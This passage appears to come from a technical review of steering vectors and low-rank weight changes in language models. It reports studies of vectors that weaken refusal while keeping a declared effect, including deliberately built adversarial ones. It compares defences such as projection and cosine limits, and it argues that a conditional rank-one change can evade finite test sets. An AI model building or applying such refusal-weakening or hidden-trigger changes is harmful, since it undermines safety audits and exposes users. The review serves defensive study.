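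The vector storing the text received 20 to 60 percent of all attention in some intermediate layers, so attention seemed a likely cause of the drop in HellaSwag accuracy. Tarasov and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the vector in chosen layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it only in late layers, where the vector received the most attention, had almost no effect.

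The large share of attention is therefore a side effect. Kuratov and colleagues' results support this conclusion, because Mamba 1.4B, a model without attention, also reproduced 512 tokens from one vector.

Storing a text may not require damaging the model, even though the same early layers both read the text and cause the damage. The vector was optimised only to reproduce the text, not to preserve anything else. When Tarasov and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing the hidden states in the first four layers, Llama 3.1 8B stored 1,795 tokens on average, more than without the penalty. But a similar penalty reduced the capacity of SmolLM2 1.7B from 335 tokens to 243.

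### How the frozen model limits capacity

A crammed vector is useful only with a model that can decode it. Tarasov and colleagues tested how the model affects capacity by keeping only the first few layers of several models, briefly retraining what remained, and repeating the experiment. The table gives the average number of tokens stored.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Whole model |
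|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3 8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

They conclude that capacity rises with depth. SmolLM2 is an exception, since a version cut to its first eight layers stored more than the full 24-layer model, perhaps because the shortened model had received extra training. Capacity also rose with vector width in three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers each, where vectors of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers stored 42, 85 and 429 tokens respectively.

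An input vector can store some text even when the model's layers are untrained. When Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the layers of SmolLM2 1.7B with random weights and kept its trained embeddings, a vector still stored 148 tokens. Randomising only the final matrix, which turns hidden states into scores for tokens, cut the number to 34. Much of the effect may therefore come from tuning the input to a deep network. What the model learned about language would then reduce the number of bits that the input must supply.

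The optimiser also limits the measured capacity. Writing the vector as a combination of 256 adjustable directions raised the average capacity from 335 to 957 tokens in SmolLM2 1.7B and from 1,438 to 1,697 in Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary search could have reached the same vectors but failed to find them. The measured capacities are therefore lower bounds, and a better optimiser could raise them without changing the model.

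### A stored text beside a declared effect

These experiments show that an 8 KB file can hold a long, specific text, but not that the text can stay hidden. Each vector occupies one input position, stores a single text, and makes the model write that text instead of its usual output. To stay hidden, the text would have to appear only where the usual checks miss it, without changing the vector's declared effect.

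The position in the input matters least of these differences. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) fitted steering vectors of 768 numbers to sentences of up to 128 tokens. They added each vector to the hidden states of a small GPT-2 model and let the model write freely. The model reproduced the sentences perfectly when they added the vectors at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but adding them just before the output hardly worked. Random sequences of tokens were harder to recover than sentences from books, so these vectors also relied on the model's knowledge of language.

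Subramani and colleagues then added a second component to some of these vectors. They subtracted the average vector for positive restaurant reviews from the average for negative ones and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a single sentence. At multipliers of 0.5 and 1, the model still wrote "the taste is excellent!" At 2, it wrote that the taste was unpleasant. The new component had no visible effect until it was large enough to change the stored sentence, so the two effects were far from independent.

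In one MMLU test, the vector stored only the worked examples, and the question followed as ordinary text. This test comes closer to showing whether a model can work normally with a stored text in its input. Llama 3.1 8B gave a validly formatted answer to every question, but its accuracy fell by 15 points. Gemma 3 4B lost only 2 points, but its vectors rarely reproduced a text perfectly in the other tests, so they may not have contained all the examples. The stored examples were also relevant to the task, unlike a hidden text.

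None of the cramming studies measures how many tokens a model can recite for each amount of change in a steering vector's declared effect. A direct test would compare two steering vectors for the same declared behaviour, such as formality, one of which also makes the model recite a harmless passage after one particular prompt. The experimenter would apply both at every token, at several strengths, and compare formality, general ability and fluency on prompts not used to fit them. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change in the declared effect comes from length alone.

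In a related experiment on image classifiers, Yang, Sun and colleagues (*SWAP*, 2025) trained soft prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text labels. Soft prompts are small sets of trained input vectors that adapt a model to a task. The team trained these prompts both to classify images as usual and to rank a list of extra labels, such as "Target 1", in a secret order that identifies the owner. Ordinary users never include those labels, so they never see the order.

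In one test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the check for the secret order succeeded 99.98 percent of the time. Accuracy on the classes used in training was 75.9 percent, the highest among the eight watermarking methods compared. Three methods that instead made the classifier mislabel specially marked images reached 72.1 to 73.2 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to a conflict between mislabelling and the main task. An undeclared effect may therefore do little harm to the declared task if it appears only in cases that task never uses.

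However, a soft prompt can consist of several vectors, and the hidden order contains little information. The order of ten extra labels would convey at most log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, while one crammed vector supplied 4,866 bits to Llama 3.1 8B.

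## Steering vectors that also weaken refusal

Chat models are trained to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. A steering vector for an unrelated trait can weaken this refusal, and researchers have measured this side effect more thoroughly than any other undeclared effect of steering. It was unintended in most of the cases they studied.

### Ordinary traits in six models

The tests rely on the refusal direction. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding this direction to the hidden state makes a model decline harmless requests, while removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The usual estimate is another mean difference:

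r = (average hidden state on harmful prompts) − (average hidden state on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂. A steering vector pushes the model towards refusing if its cosine similarity with r̂ is positive, and away from refusing if it is negative.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made mean-difference vectors for nine traits with no explicit link to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and a tendency to make things up. They applied each vector at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model received 100 harmful requests, first as written and then inside two simple templates that discourage refusal. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Below, harmful compliance means the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

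On plain requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's effect was hard to predict from the name of its trait. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness weakened refusal, while vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened it.

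The cosine with r̂ was a much better predictor. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast harmful compliance rose with the multiplier, then correlated this rate with the cosine. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. Under the templates it was −0.80 or stronger, except in Qwen2.5 3B under one template, where it was 0.15. Steering changed that model's compliance by only 1.4 points on average in that test, so there was little effect to predict. Each correlation comes from only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models and prompts.

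The table shows how much faster harmful compliance rose, in percentage points per unit of multiplier, for each 0.1 decrease in a vector's cosine with r̂.

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.2 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 18.1 | 15.4 |
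| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.9 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. In the Qwen family, this holds under the templates, but the figures barely differ on plain requests. Vector length may also contribute to the effect, since the analysis measures overlap only by cosine, which ignores length. In a later study of three models, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained with half the multiplier for Qwen2.5 14B because its hidden states at the chosen layer were larger. The same multiplier may therefore add a longer vector in a larger model.

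### Why benign tests miss the effect

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found the same side effect in vectors that a developer might well use in a product. One vector, extracted only from harmless requests, made models less likely to refuse. It raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. Another steered models to answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read. In Llama 2 7B it raised the share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 11.5 percent, which a test of the format alone would have missed.

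Xiong and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Suppose the model computes a refusal score w·h from its hidden state h, and refuses when the score is above some value. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

w·h + α(w·v)

The second term is the same for every prompt. Suppose the model refuses when a prompt scores above a threshold of 0, and the vector lowers every score by 2. An ordinary question drops from −6 to −8, and the model still answers it. A harmful request drops from 5 to 3, and the model still refuses. But if a harmful request drops from 1 to −1, the model now answers it. The constant shift therefore changes the model's response only to prompts that scored just above the threshold.

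The same arithmetic could explain why the templates mattered so much in the six-model study. A template that discourages refusal brings harmful requests closer to the threshold, so a push of the same size changes more answers.

A harmless request that looks suspicious might also have a score of 1, and steering would turn a needless refusal into an answer. Weakened refusal can therefore look like an improvement on a test of harmless requests. In Gemma 7B, Xiong and colleagues' first vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 percent to 1 percent, as intended. Li and colleagues also found fewer needless refusals with the self-awareness vector. Tests of general ability did not reliably reveal the weakened refusal either. For the three traits they checked, scores on a trivia test moved by at most 3.7 points, and MMLU scores moved by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models.

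Some direct evidence supports the threshold account. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts at every layer they examined. Steering also changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the hidden states, steering moved about 60 percent of harmful prompts to the harmless side, but this is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

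Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model on harmful requests before release, and again whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. A vector that passes this test in conversation could still make an agent less safe. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gradually weakened the refusal direction and compared refusals in conversation with refusals to use a tool, such as a program the model can call. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusals to use a tool broke down with less weakening.

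*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that write out their reasoning, the hidden state and the written reasoning both contribute to refusal. Steering had less effect when the experimenters kept the original reasoning fixed than when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. An auditor should therefore let the steered model write its own reasoning.

### Projecting out the refusal direction

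In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) deliberately built vectors that weaken refusal while keeping a declared effect. The researchers tried several checks on the same vectors, which makes their results useful to defenders. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four declared effects each: answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold text.

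With these vectors, the models answered 20 to 55 percent of plain harmful requests. With honest vectors for the same effects, they answered less than 11 percent in seven of the eight cases. The declared effect was within 7 points of the honest vector's in six cases and stronger in the other two. Seven of the eight vectors were between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as their honest counterparts. Neither a benign test nor a length check would have raised much suspicion. The cosine with the refusal direction did distinguish them, with an absolute value of 0.22 to 0.59, compared with at most 0.10 for the honest vectors.

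The simplest repair is to remove the part of the vector that lies along r̂:

v′ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

The inner product v·r̂ measures how far v points along the refusal direction r̂. Subtracting (v·r̂)r̂ from v leaves a vector perpendicular to r̂. For example, a vector of length 15 whose cosine with r̂ is −0.4 has a component of −6 along r̂, and removing that component leaves a vector of length 13.7. This repair does not change the declared push if the declared direction is perpendicular to r̂. If v consists only of a declared direction whose cosine with r̂ is 0.3, the repair removes 9 percent of the declared push, because the fraction lost is the square of the cosine.

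In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' experiments, projection removed an average of 82 percent of the excess harmful compliance, which is the difference in harmful compliance between the altered and honest vectors. The declared effect changed by at most 9 points and hardly at all on average. Projection also did little damage to honest vectors, so a user could apply it to every downloaded vector without deciding which ones to suspect. The experiments used the study's estimate of the refusal direction, and a defender who starts from different prompts would get a somewhat different estimate.

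Projection is much less effective against accidental side effects. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors for ordinary traits, the average size of the change in harmful compliance, whether up or down, shrank by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power seeking and self-awareness, and found that projection removed 13 percent of the excess compliance in Qwen2.5 7B, 15 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 45 percent in Qwen2.5 14B.

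This is probably because vectors opposed to r̂ also tend to oppose other directions involved in refusal. That would explain why the cosine with r̂ predicted the side effect so well, but removing r̂ from the vector would leave its opposition to the other directions in place. Several studies find more than one such direction. *Minionese* cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues against a single direction. Li and colleagues add that later layers may recreate a refusal component after the repair has removed it from the vector.

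The deliberately built vectors were easier to repair because most of their effect came from the one direction that the defence removed. The 82 percent figure therefore applies to vectors with a large component along r̂, and may not hold for vectors that weaken refusal in another way, whether by accident or by design.

### Cosine thresholds

A site that hosts steering vectors could instead reject any file whose cosine with r̂ is too negative. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested such a rule only on the lowercase vector for Llama 3.1 8B. They limited the absolute cosine of new vectors and measured how much of the undeclared effect remained. At a limit of 0.10, harmful compliance was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the honest vector and 55 percent without a limit, so the limited vectors kept 3 percent of the excess over the honest vector. The model still wrote in lowercase in 87 percent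 of its answers, compared with 83 percent for the honest vector.

Even with the cosine limited to 0.30, no more than 9 percent of the excess harmful compliance remained. Without a limit, the vectors had an average cosine of 0.48. Harmful compliance therefore rose steeply somewhere between 0.30 and 0.48, as expected if many requests switch from refusal to compliance at about the same push.

A cosine limit of 0.30 would still be too high in general. The other seven vectors all raised harmful compliance by at least 19 points, though one had an average cosine of only 0.22. The multipliers ranged from 2 for the lowercase vector in Llama to 4 for several others, so vectors with the same cosine could produce pushes of different sizes. A sound rule would limit the push, αLc, at the strongest setting people are likely to use.

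The right limit also depends on the model and the prompts. In Li and colleagues' linear fit for Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine of −0.10 adds about 3 points of harmful compliance per unit of multiplier on plain requests, but 24 under the second template. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested their limit only on plain requests to a much smaller model.

### Learning which direction to remove

Because the standard refusal direction accounts for so little of the accidental effect, Li and Kasneci let an optimiser search for a better direction to remove. Their method takes a steering vector v and a unit vector b, and computes

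v* = (v − (v·b)b) × |v| / |v − (v·b)b|

The last factor restores the vector's original length. The search adjusts b to make refusal words at least as likely on harmful prompts as they are without steering, subject to two conditions. On prompts that bring out the declared trait, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector. On harmless prompts, refusal words must not become more likely than they are without steering. Whenever b violates a condition, the search gives that condition more weight. One search took about 90 to 120 minutes on a single GPU.

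The table gives harmful compliance at a multiplier of 1, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of prompt. Three of the seven kinds did not appear in training.

| Vector applied | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

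The corrected vectors kept on average 105 percent of the declared effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. On harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate was up to about 4 points higher than with the original vectors. The repair was less complete at higher multipliers. With the corrected corrigibility vector at a multiplier of 1.5, harmful compliance in Llama was 12.5 points above the unsteered level on one kind of prompt. The search had used multipliers of at most 0.5 for that model.

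Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part, but the success of their repair does not show that the original vector had one bad component to remove. Removing a freely chosen direction b from v and then restoring the length can produce any vector of the same length that lies less than 90 degrees from v. To reach a particular target, the search need only choose b as the direction of the difference between v and its projection on the target. The corrected vector can therefore contain components that v never had, including a push towards refusal, which would explain how the repair could leave two of the models safer than they were without steering. The method is still useful because it finds a better vector near the original.

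The learned directions also differed between traits, with pairwise cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used in the search. This reduced harmful compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points above the unsteered level. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself lowered compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. An auditor who wants the full benefit therefore has to run a new search for each steering vector.

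### Removing one, two, four or eight directions

If several directions control refusal, removing several should work better than removing one. Li and Kasneci tested this in Qwen2.5 7B with vectors for power seeking and for concise answers. The figures below are changes from the unsteered model. A higher power-seeking score means more power seeking, and a more negative length score means shorter answers.

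| Directions removed | Power seeking: harmful compliance (points) | Power seeking: trait score (0–10) | Conciseness: harmful compliance (points) | Conciseness: length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +8.0 | −10.69 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | −12.3 | −10.91 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | −11.6 | −10.85 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | −11.4 | −10.32 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | −10.3 | −10.66 |

Removing one direction did not weaken the declared effect. Removing two from the power-seeking vector reduced harmful compliance by a further 1.9 points but weakened the declared effect by more than half. Removing four or eight weakened the declared effect by about a seventh and did not improve safety. For the conciseness vector, the number of directions removed made little difference to the declared effect, and removing one gave the best safety.

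Li and Kasneci's comparison cannot show how many directions are involved, though they take the result as a sign that one direction captures most of the problem. Removing k perpendicular directions from v subtracts k components, which add up to a single vector p. Removing only the direction of p from v subtracts the same p. So the search can achieve with one learned direction anything it can achieve with eight. The differences in the table must come from how well each search went, not from the number of directions. Using two directions was worse for the declared effect than using either one or four, which fits this explanation.

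The number of directions does matter when they are fixed in advance, for example when an auditor has a list of eight known refusal directions and wants a vector perpendicular to all of them. If the eight are perpendicular to each other and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the declared direction, removing them reduces the declared push by 8 percent. If each cosine is 0.3, the reduction is 72 percent. These figures come from the squared-cosine budget, applied here to the declared direction.

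Researchers can partly choose how much of a vector's declared effect to give up to lower harmful compliance. In Qwen2.5 14B, Li and Kasneci varied how far the corrected power-seeking vector could depart from the original's predictions. The strictest limit achieved nearly all of the reduction in harmful compliance, bringing it 2.7 points below the unsteered level, while the vector kept 93 percent of its declared effect. With a limit ten times looser, compliance was 4.0 points below the unsteered level, but the vector kept only 40 percent of its effect.

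### Robust averaging of the training pairs

A user who has the examples used to compute a vector, not just the finished vector, can try to keep unwanted components out when computing it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six behaviours from 800 training pairs each, replaced or altered a share of the pairs, and measured the resulting vectors in three models.

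The effect of bad pairs follows from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose a share ε of the pairs belongs to another behaviour whose own vector is w. The mean difference is then

(1 − ε)v + εw

If ε is 0.2 and the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the declared vector and 0.24 with the other. If the bad pairs only have their labels swapped, the mean difference is (1 − 2ε)v, so swapping 20 percent of the labels shortens the vector by 40 percent without changing its direction.

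The experiments agree well with this picture. Swapped labels mainly shortened the vectors, which a user could largely correct by tuning the multiplier. Steering towards the declared behaviour still mostly worked when 10 to 20 percent of the pairs were corrupted, whatever the kind of corruption. Pairs from another behaviour did the most damage because they changed the vector's direction and could add a second effect. Anderson and colleagues point out that this second effect may go unnoticed because the declared effect changes so little.

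Their remedy replaces the ordinary average with the Lee–Valiant estimator, which outliers affect less. The estimator first uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data. It then averages again, giving points outside that region less weight the further away they are. With random text in up to 30 percent of the pairs, the resulting vectors steered as well as vectors from clean data alone. With swapped labels, they steered nearly as well, except at 40 percent corruption. When the added pairs came from a behaviour whose vector pointed roughly the opposite way, the estimator removed most of the second effect.

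The estimator can fail when the two behaviours resemble each other. Vectors for wealth seeking and power seeking had a cosine similarity of 0.77, and there the estimator treated some genuine examples as outliers and the corrected vector moved closer to the added behaviour. Other robust estimators, including the median of means and two methods that discard outliers, did little better than the ordinary average. Using ten times as many examples did not change the results much.

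Robust averaging also cannot help with the accidental side effects described above. The JSON vector weakened refusal even though nobody had tampered with its examples. If most of the pairs contain the unwanted component, there are no outliers to discount.

### Splitting a vector into named parts

In the remaining approach, Hiramatsu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split steering vectors into parts, without assuming that the bad examples are a minority. The autoencoder has 16 parts available and uses about four of them to rebuild each difference between paired hidden states. To name a part, they steer the model with it alone and have a language model describe what changed in the answers. Other language models then discard parts that are vague, irrelevant or duplicates.

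Two to seven parts survived selection in each of eight settings. A vector that contrasted medical answers with general ones split into parts such as cell signalling, medical treatment and references to research. The parts had more consistent effects than the whole vector. When a language model described what each vector added to 128 answers, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole medical vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for their parts. Some of this gain came from discarding weak candidates, since randomly chosen differences also improved after the same selection. Some parts of a vector that contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones concerned refusing requests. Removing one of these parts clearly changed the model's behaviour at the earlier of two layers but had little effect at the later one.

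This method has two weaknesses for an auditor. First, it needs the original examples, because the autoencoder learns from hundreds of thousands of differences or more, and a finished vector is only their average. Second, the naming step uses ordinary instructions, where a part that affects only answers to harmful requests would produce no visible change. The judges might therefore discard that part as noise or name it after a minor change in style.

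### What each defence must know in advance

All of these methods need either some prior knowledge of the undeclared effect or clean data. Projection and cosine thresholds need the undeclared direction itself. Li and Kasneci's search does not need the direction, but it needs prompts on which the undeclared effect appears and a way to score the answers. Robust averaging needs training pairs that are mostly clean. Splitting a vector into parts needs the original pairs and someone to recognise the unwanted part.

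Refusal is an unusually easy side effect to audit because there are public collections of harmful requests, standard ways to judge the answers and a well-known method for estimating the refusal direction. Even so, removing this direction eliminated less than half of the accidental effect in every model tested. If a vector instead made a model recommend one brand of medicine whenever a user described a rare disease, an auditor who had not already guessed this would have no list of prompts to try and no direction to remove.

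## What a rank-one weight change can do that a vector cannot

A rank-one weight change can itself make a model recommend one brand of medicine only to certain users, because what it adds to the model's activations depends on the input. A steering vector would have to rely on the rest of the model to identify those users.

### A push that depends on the input

We can write a rank-one change as

ΔW = s u wᵀ

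where u and w are vectors of length 1 and s is a number that sets the strength. For an input x, the change adds

s (w·x) u = s |x| cos θ u

to the matrix's output, where θ is the angle between x and w.

Suppose the inputs have length 100 and s is 0.15. An input that points along w gets a push of 15, the same length as the steering vector in the earlier examples. A random input in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of 1/64 with w, so its push is about 0.23. An input perpendicular to w gets no push, and one pointing the opposite way gets a push of −15.

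Raising s multiplies all of these pushes by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 64. But the model's response need not be proportional to the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that small pushes have little effect, so a push of 15 could change an answer while a push of 0.23 has no visible effect.

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA adapters in the same way. Each row of A is a condition, and the matching column of B is its push. An ordinary adapter applies every pair to every input, at least slightly. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) makes the conditions sharper by setting negative values of a·x to zero and keeping only the k largest, which switches off most pairs for any one input.

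Rank-one changes can also have large effects. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a rank-one change for every projection matrix in Qwen2.5 32B, 448 in total. Together they recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks.

### Adapters that behave like steering vectors

Many trained adapters seem to make little use of their conditions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded the vectors that adapters added at the last 20 tokens of two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapters added vectors along nearly the same line on both texts. Cosine ignores length, so this does not show that the added vector was constant. A rank-one change to one matrix would give the same result whatever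 its condition, because it can only add multiples of one vector.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) provides stronger evidence by replacing the adapter altogether. It reports that in every setting tested, a single steering vector reproduced the behaviour a LoRA had learned. The geometry of hidden states may explain this. If all the inputs share a large common part and w points partly along it, w·x is nearly the same for every input, and the rank-one change acts much like a fixed vector.

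Some tasks need more than a vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems for most models. Where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. The paper attributes this to LoRA's more targeted changes, but LoRA also has many more trainable parameters than a vector, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

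### Why a finite test set can miss the condition

Let c be the smallest fraction of the largest possible push that changes the behaviour. For example, if a push of 3 is enough and an input aligned with w gets a push of 15, then c is 0.2. A test reveals the change only if some test input has a cosine with w of at least c, or of at most −c if a push the other way also has a visible effect.

Assume for now that the test inputs point in all directions equally often. The directions with a cosine above c form a cap on the unit sphere, centred on w. The bound used earlier to count nearly perpendicular directions also limits the share of the sphere that lies in this cap and the opposite one:

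P(|cos θ| > c) ≤ 2 exp(−dc²/2)

For M test inputs, the chance that at least one lands in either cap is at most M times this number, even if the inputs are related. Since an adapter acts at every token, M should count tokens rather than prompts. The table uses c = 0.2.

| Dimensions | Limit for one input | Limit for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | None (above 1) |
| 400 | 0.0007 | None (above 1) |
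| 725 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00004 |
| 4,096 | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³² |

With 4,096 evenly used dimensions, a tester would need at least about 10³⁵ random inputs for a 50% chance of finding one that triggers the change. With 100 dimensions, the true chance that an input has a large enough cosine is about 0.045, well below the limit of 0.27. A tester who tried 10,000 inputs would still almost certainly find a trigger, since about 450 of them would have a large enough cosine.

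The result also depends strongly on c. If the behaviour changes only at 80 percent of the largest push, the limit in 50 dimensions is already about one in four million per input. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) uses the same caps to estimate when one point can be separated from a sample. It likewise counts 30 or 50 dimensions as large at a threshold of 0.8. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about how an altered network can keep its results on a fixed validation set while behaving differently elsewhere.

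### How many dimensions real hidden states use

Real inputs do not point in all directions equally often, so the effective dimension matters more than d. One common measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the hidden states along their i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over n directions and is zero elsewhere, PR equals n.

After the mean is subtracted from both, the typical cosine between two unrelated hidden states is roughly 1/√PR, rather than 1/√d. This is because their squared inner product averages Σλᵢ², while the product of their average squared lengths is (Σλᵢ)².

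Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the final layer of six models. The last column below gives the share of the width that each model needed to keep its perplexity within 5 percent of normal.

| Model | Width | Participation ratio | Directions holding 90% of variance | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 | 83% |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 113 | 309 | 88% |
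| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 | 71% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the effective dimension could thus be 19, or 723, or about 2,500. At c = 0.2, how easily ordinary inputs trigger the change depends on which number is right. With 19 dimensions, a typical cosine is 0.23, so they would trigger it often. With 723, there is at most about a one percent chance that any of 10,000 test inputs would trigger it. With 2,500, the chance is negligible.

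How much ordinary tests reveal depends on where w points. If w resembles the difference between an ordinary hidden state and the mean, the participation ratio is the relevant number, and ordinary tests should reveal the change. If w points along a direction in which ordinary states barely vary, the tests reveal even less than they would if inputs were evenly spread. In Qwen2.5 7B, the 2,861 directions outside the top 723 together account for a tenth of the variance. A typical state's cosine with one of these directions is about 0.006 on average, compared with 0.017 if the states were evenly spread.

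Other studies also find that a few directions hold much of the variance, while the model's computation depends on many more. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 directions held 40 to 90 percent of the variability in six models of 6 to 32 billion parameters. Yet *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that recovering 99 percent of a model's predictive performance takes 97 percent of the hidden state's dimensions, although 39 percent is enough for the attention layers' outputs. The number of directions needed to capture the variance also varies with depth. Quemy found that one direction held 99 percent of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

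The low-variance directions seem to matter most for unusual text. When Quemy compressed GPT-2 small's final hidden states, 34 percent of tokens needed only eight dimensions for a nearly normal prediction, while 39 percent needed more than 128. Most rare tokens were in the second group. A test set of common words may therefore miss many of the directions the model uses for rare ones.

Activations vary along even fewer directions when the prompts are similar. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared prompts that each call for a one-token answer, in 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The variation most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in models of every width. This is partly by construction, because the method counts at most 12 directions in each of two groups. Activations varied less along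 the remaining directions, but disturbing those directions still changed what the models wrote.

A tester cannot infer the effective dimension from benchmark scores either. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small models with 768-dimensional hidden states, some of them to make every layer directly readable as a prediction. This reduced the effective dimension of the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, but perplexity and the scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. A tester who wants to use the coverage bound therefore has to measure the effective dimension from the hidden states.

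### AlphaSteer: a condition that protects harmless prompts

A change that responds to some inputs and leaves others alone is also useful for defence. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt stops many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, but it also makes the model refuse harmless questions. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the hidden state:

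h′ = h + λΔh

They recorded the hidden state at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts and collected these states as the columns of a matrix H_b. The constraint is

ΔH_b = 0

which means that the push vanishes on all of them. This null space concerns which inputs receive a push, whereas the null space of the output discussed earlier concerns which pushes have no effect.

To satisfy the constraint approximately, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ and treat the 60 percent with the smallest eigenvalues as null. A projection P keeps only the part of each hidden state along those directions. They then fit Δ, which acts only on this part, to map the hidden states of 2,000 malicious prompts as close as possible to a fixed refusal vector r. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting, and the problem has an exact solution that takes about 90 seconds to compute for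 Llama 3.1 8B.

The target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, so the solution Δ has the form r wᵀ, where w is confined to directions in which harmless prompts produce almost no activation. Sheng and colleagues treat Δ as a full matrix, but their formula makes it a rank-one change.

They tested it with seven kinds of jailbreak kept out of the training data. In the table, utility is the average score on four tests: general instructions, harmless questions that look harmful, and two sets of mathematics problems.

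| Model | Jailbreaks refused: no steering | Fixed vector r | AlphaSteer | Utility: no steering | Fixed vector r | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
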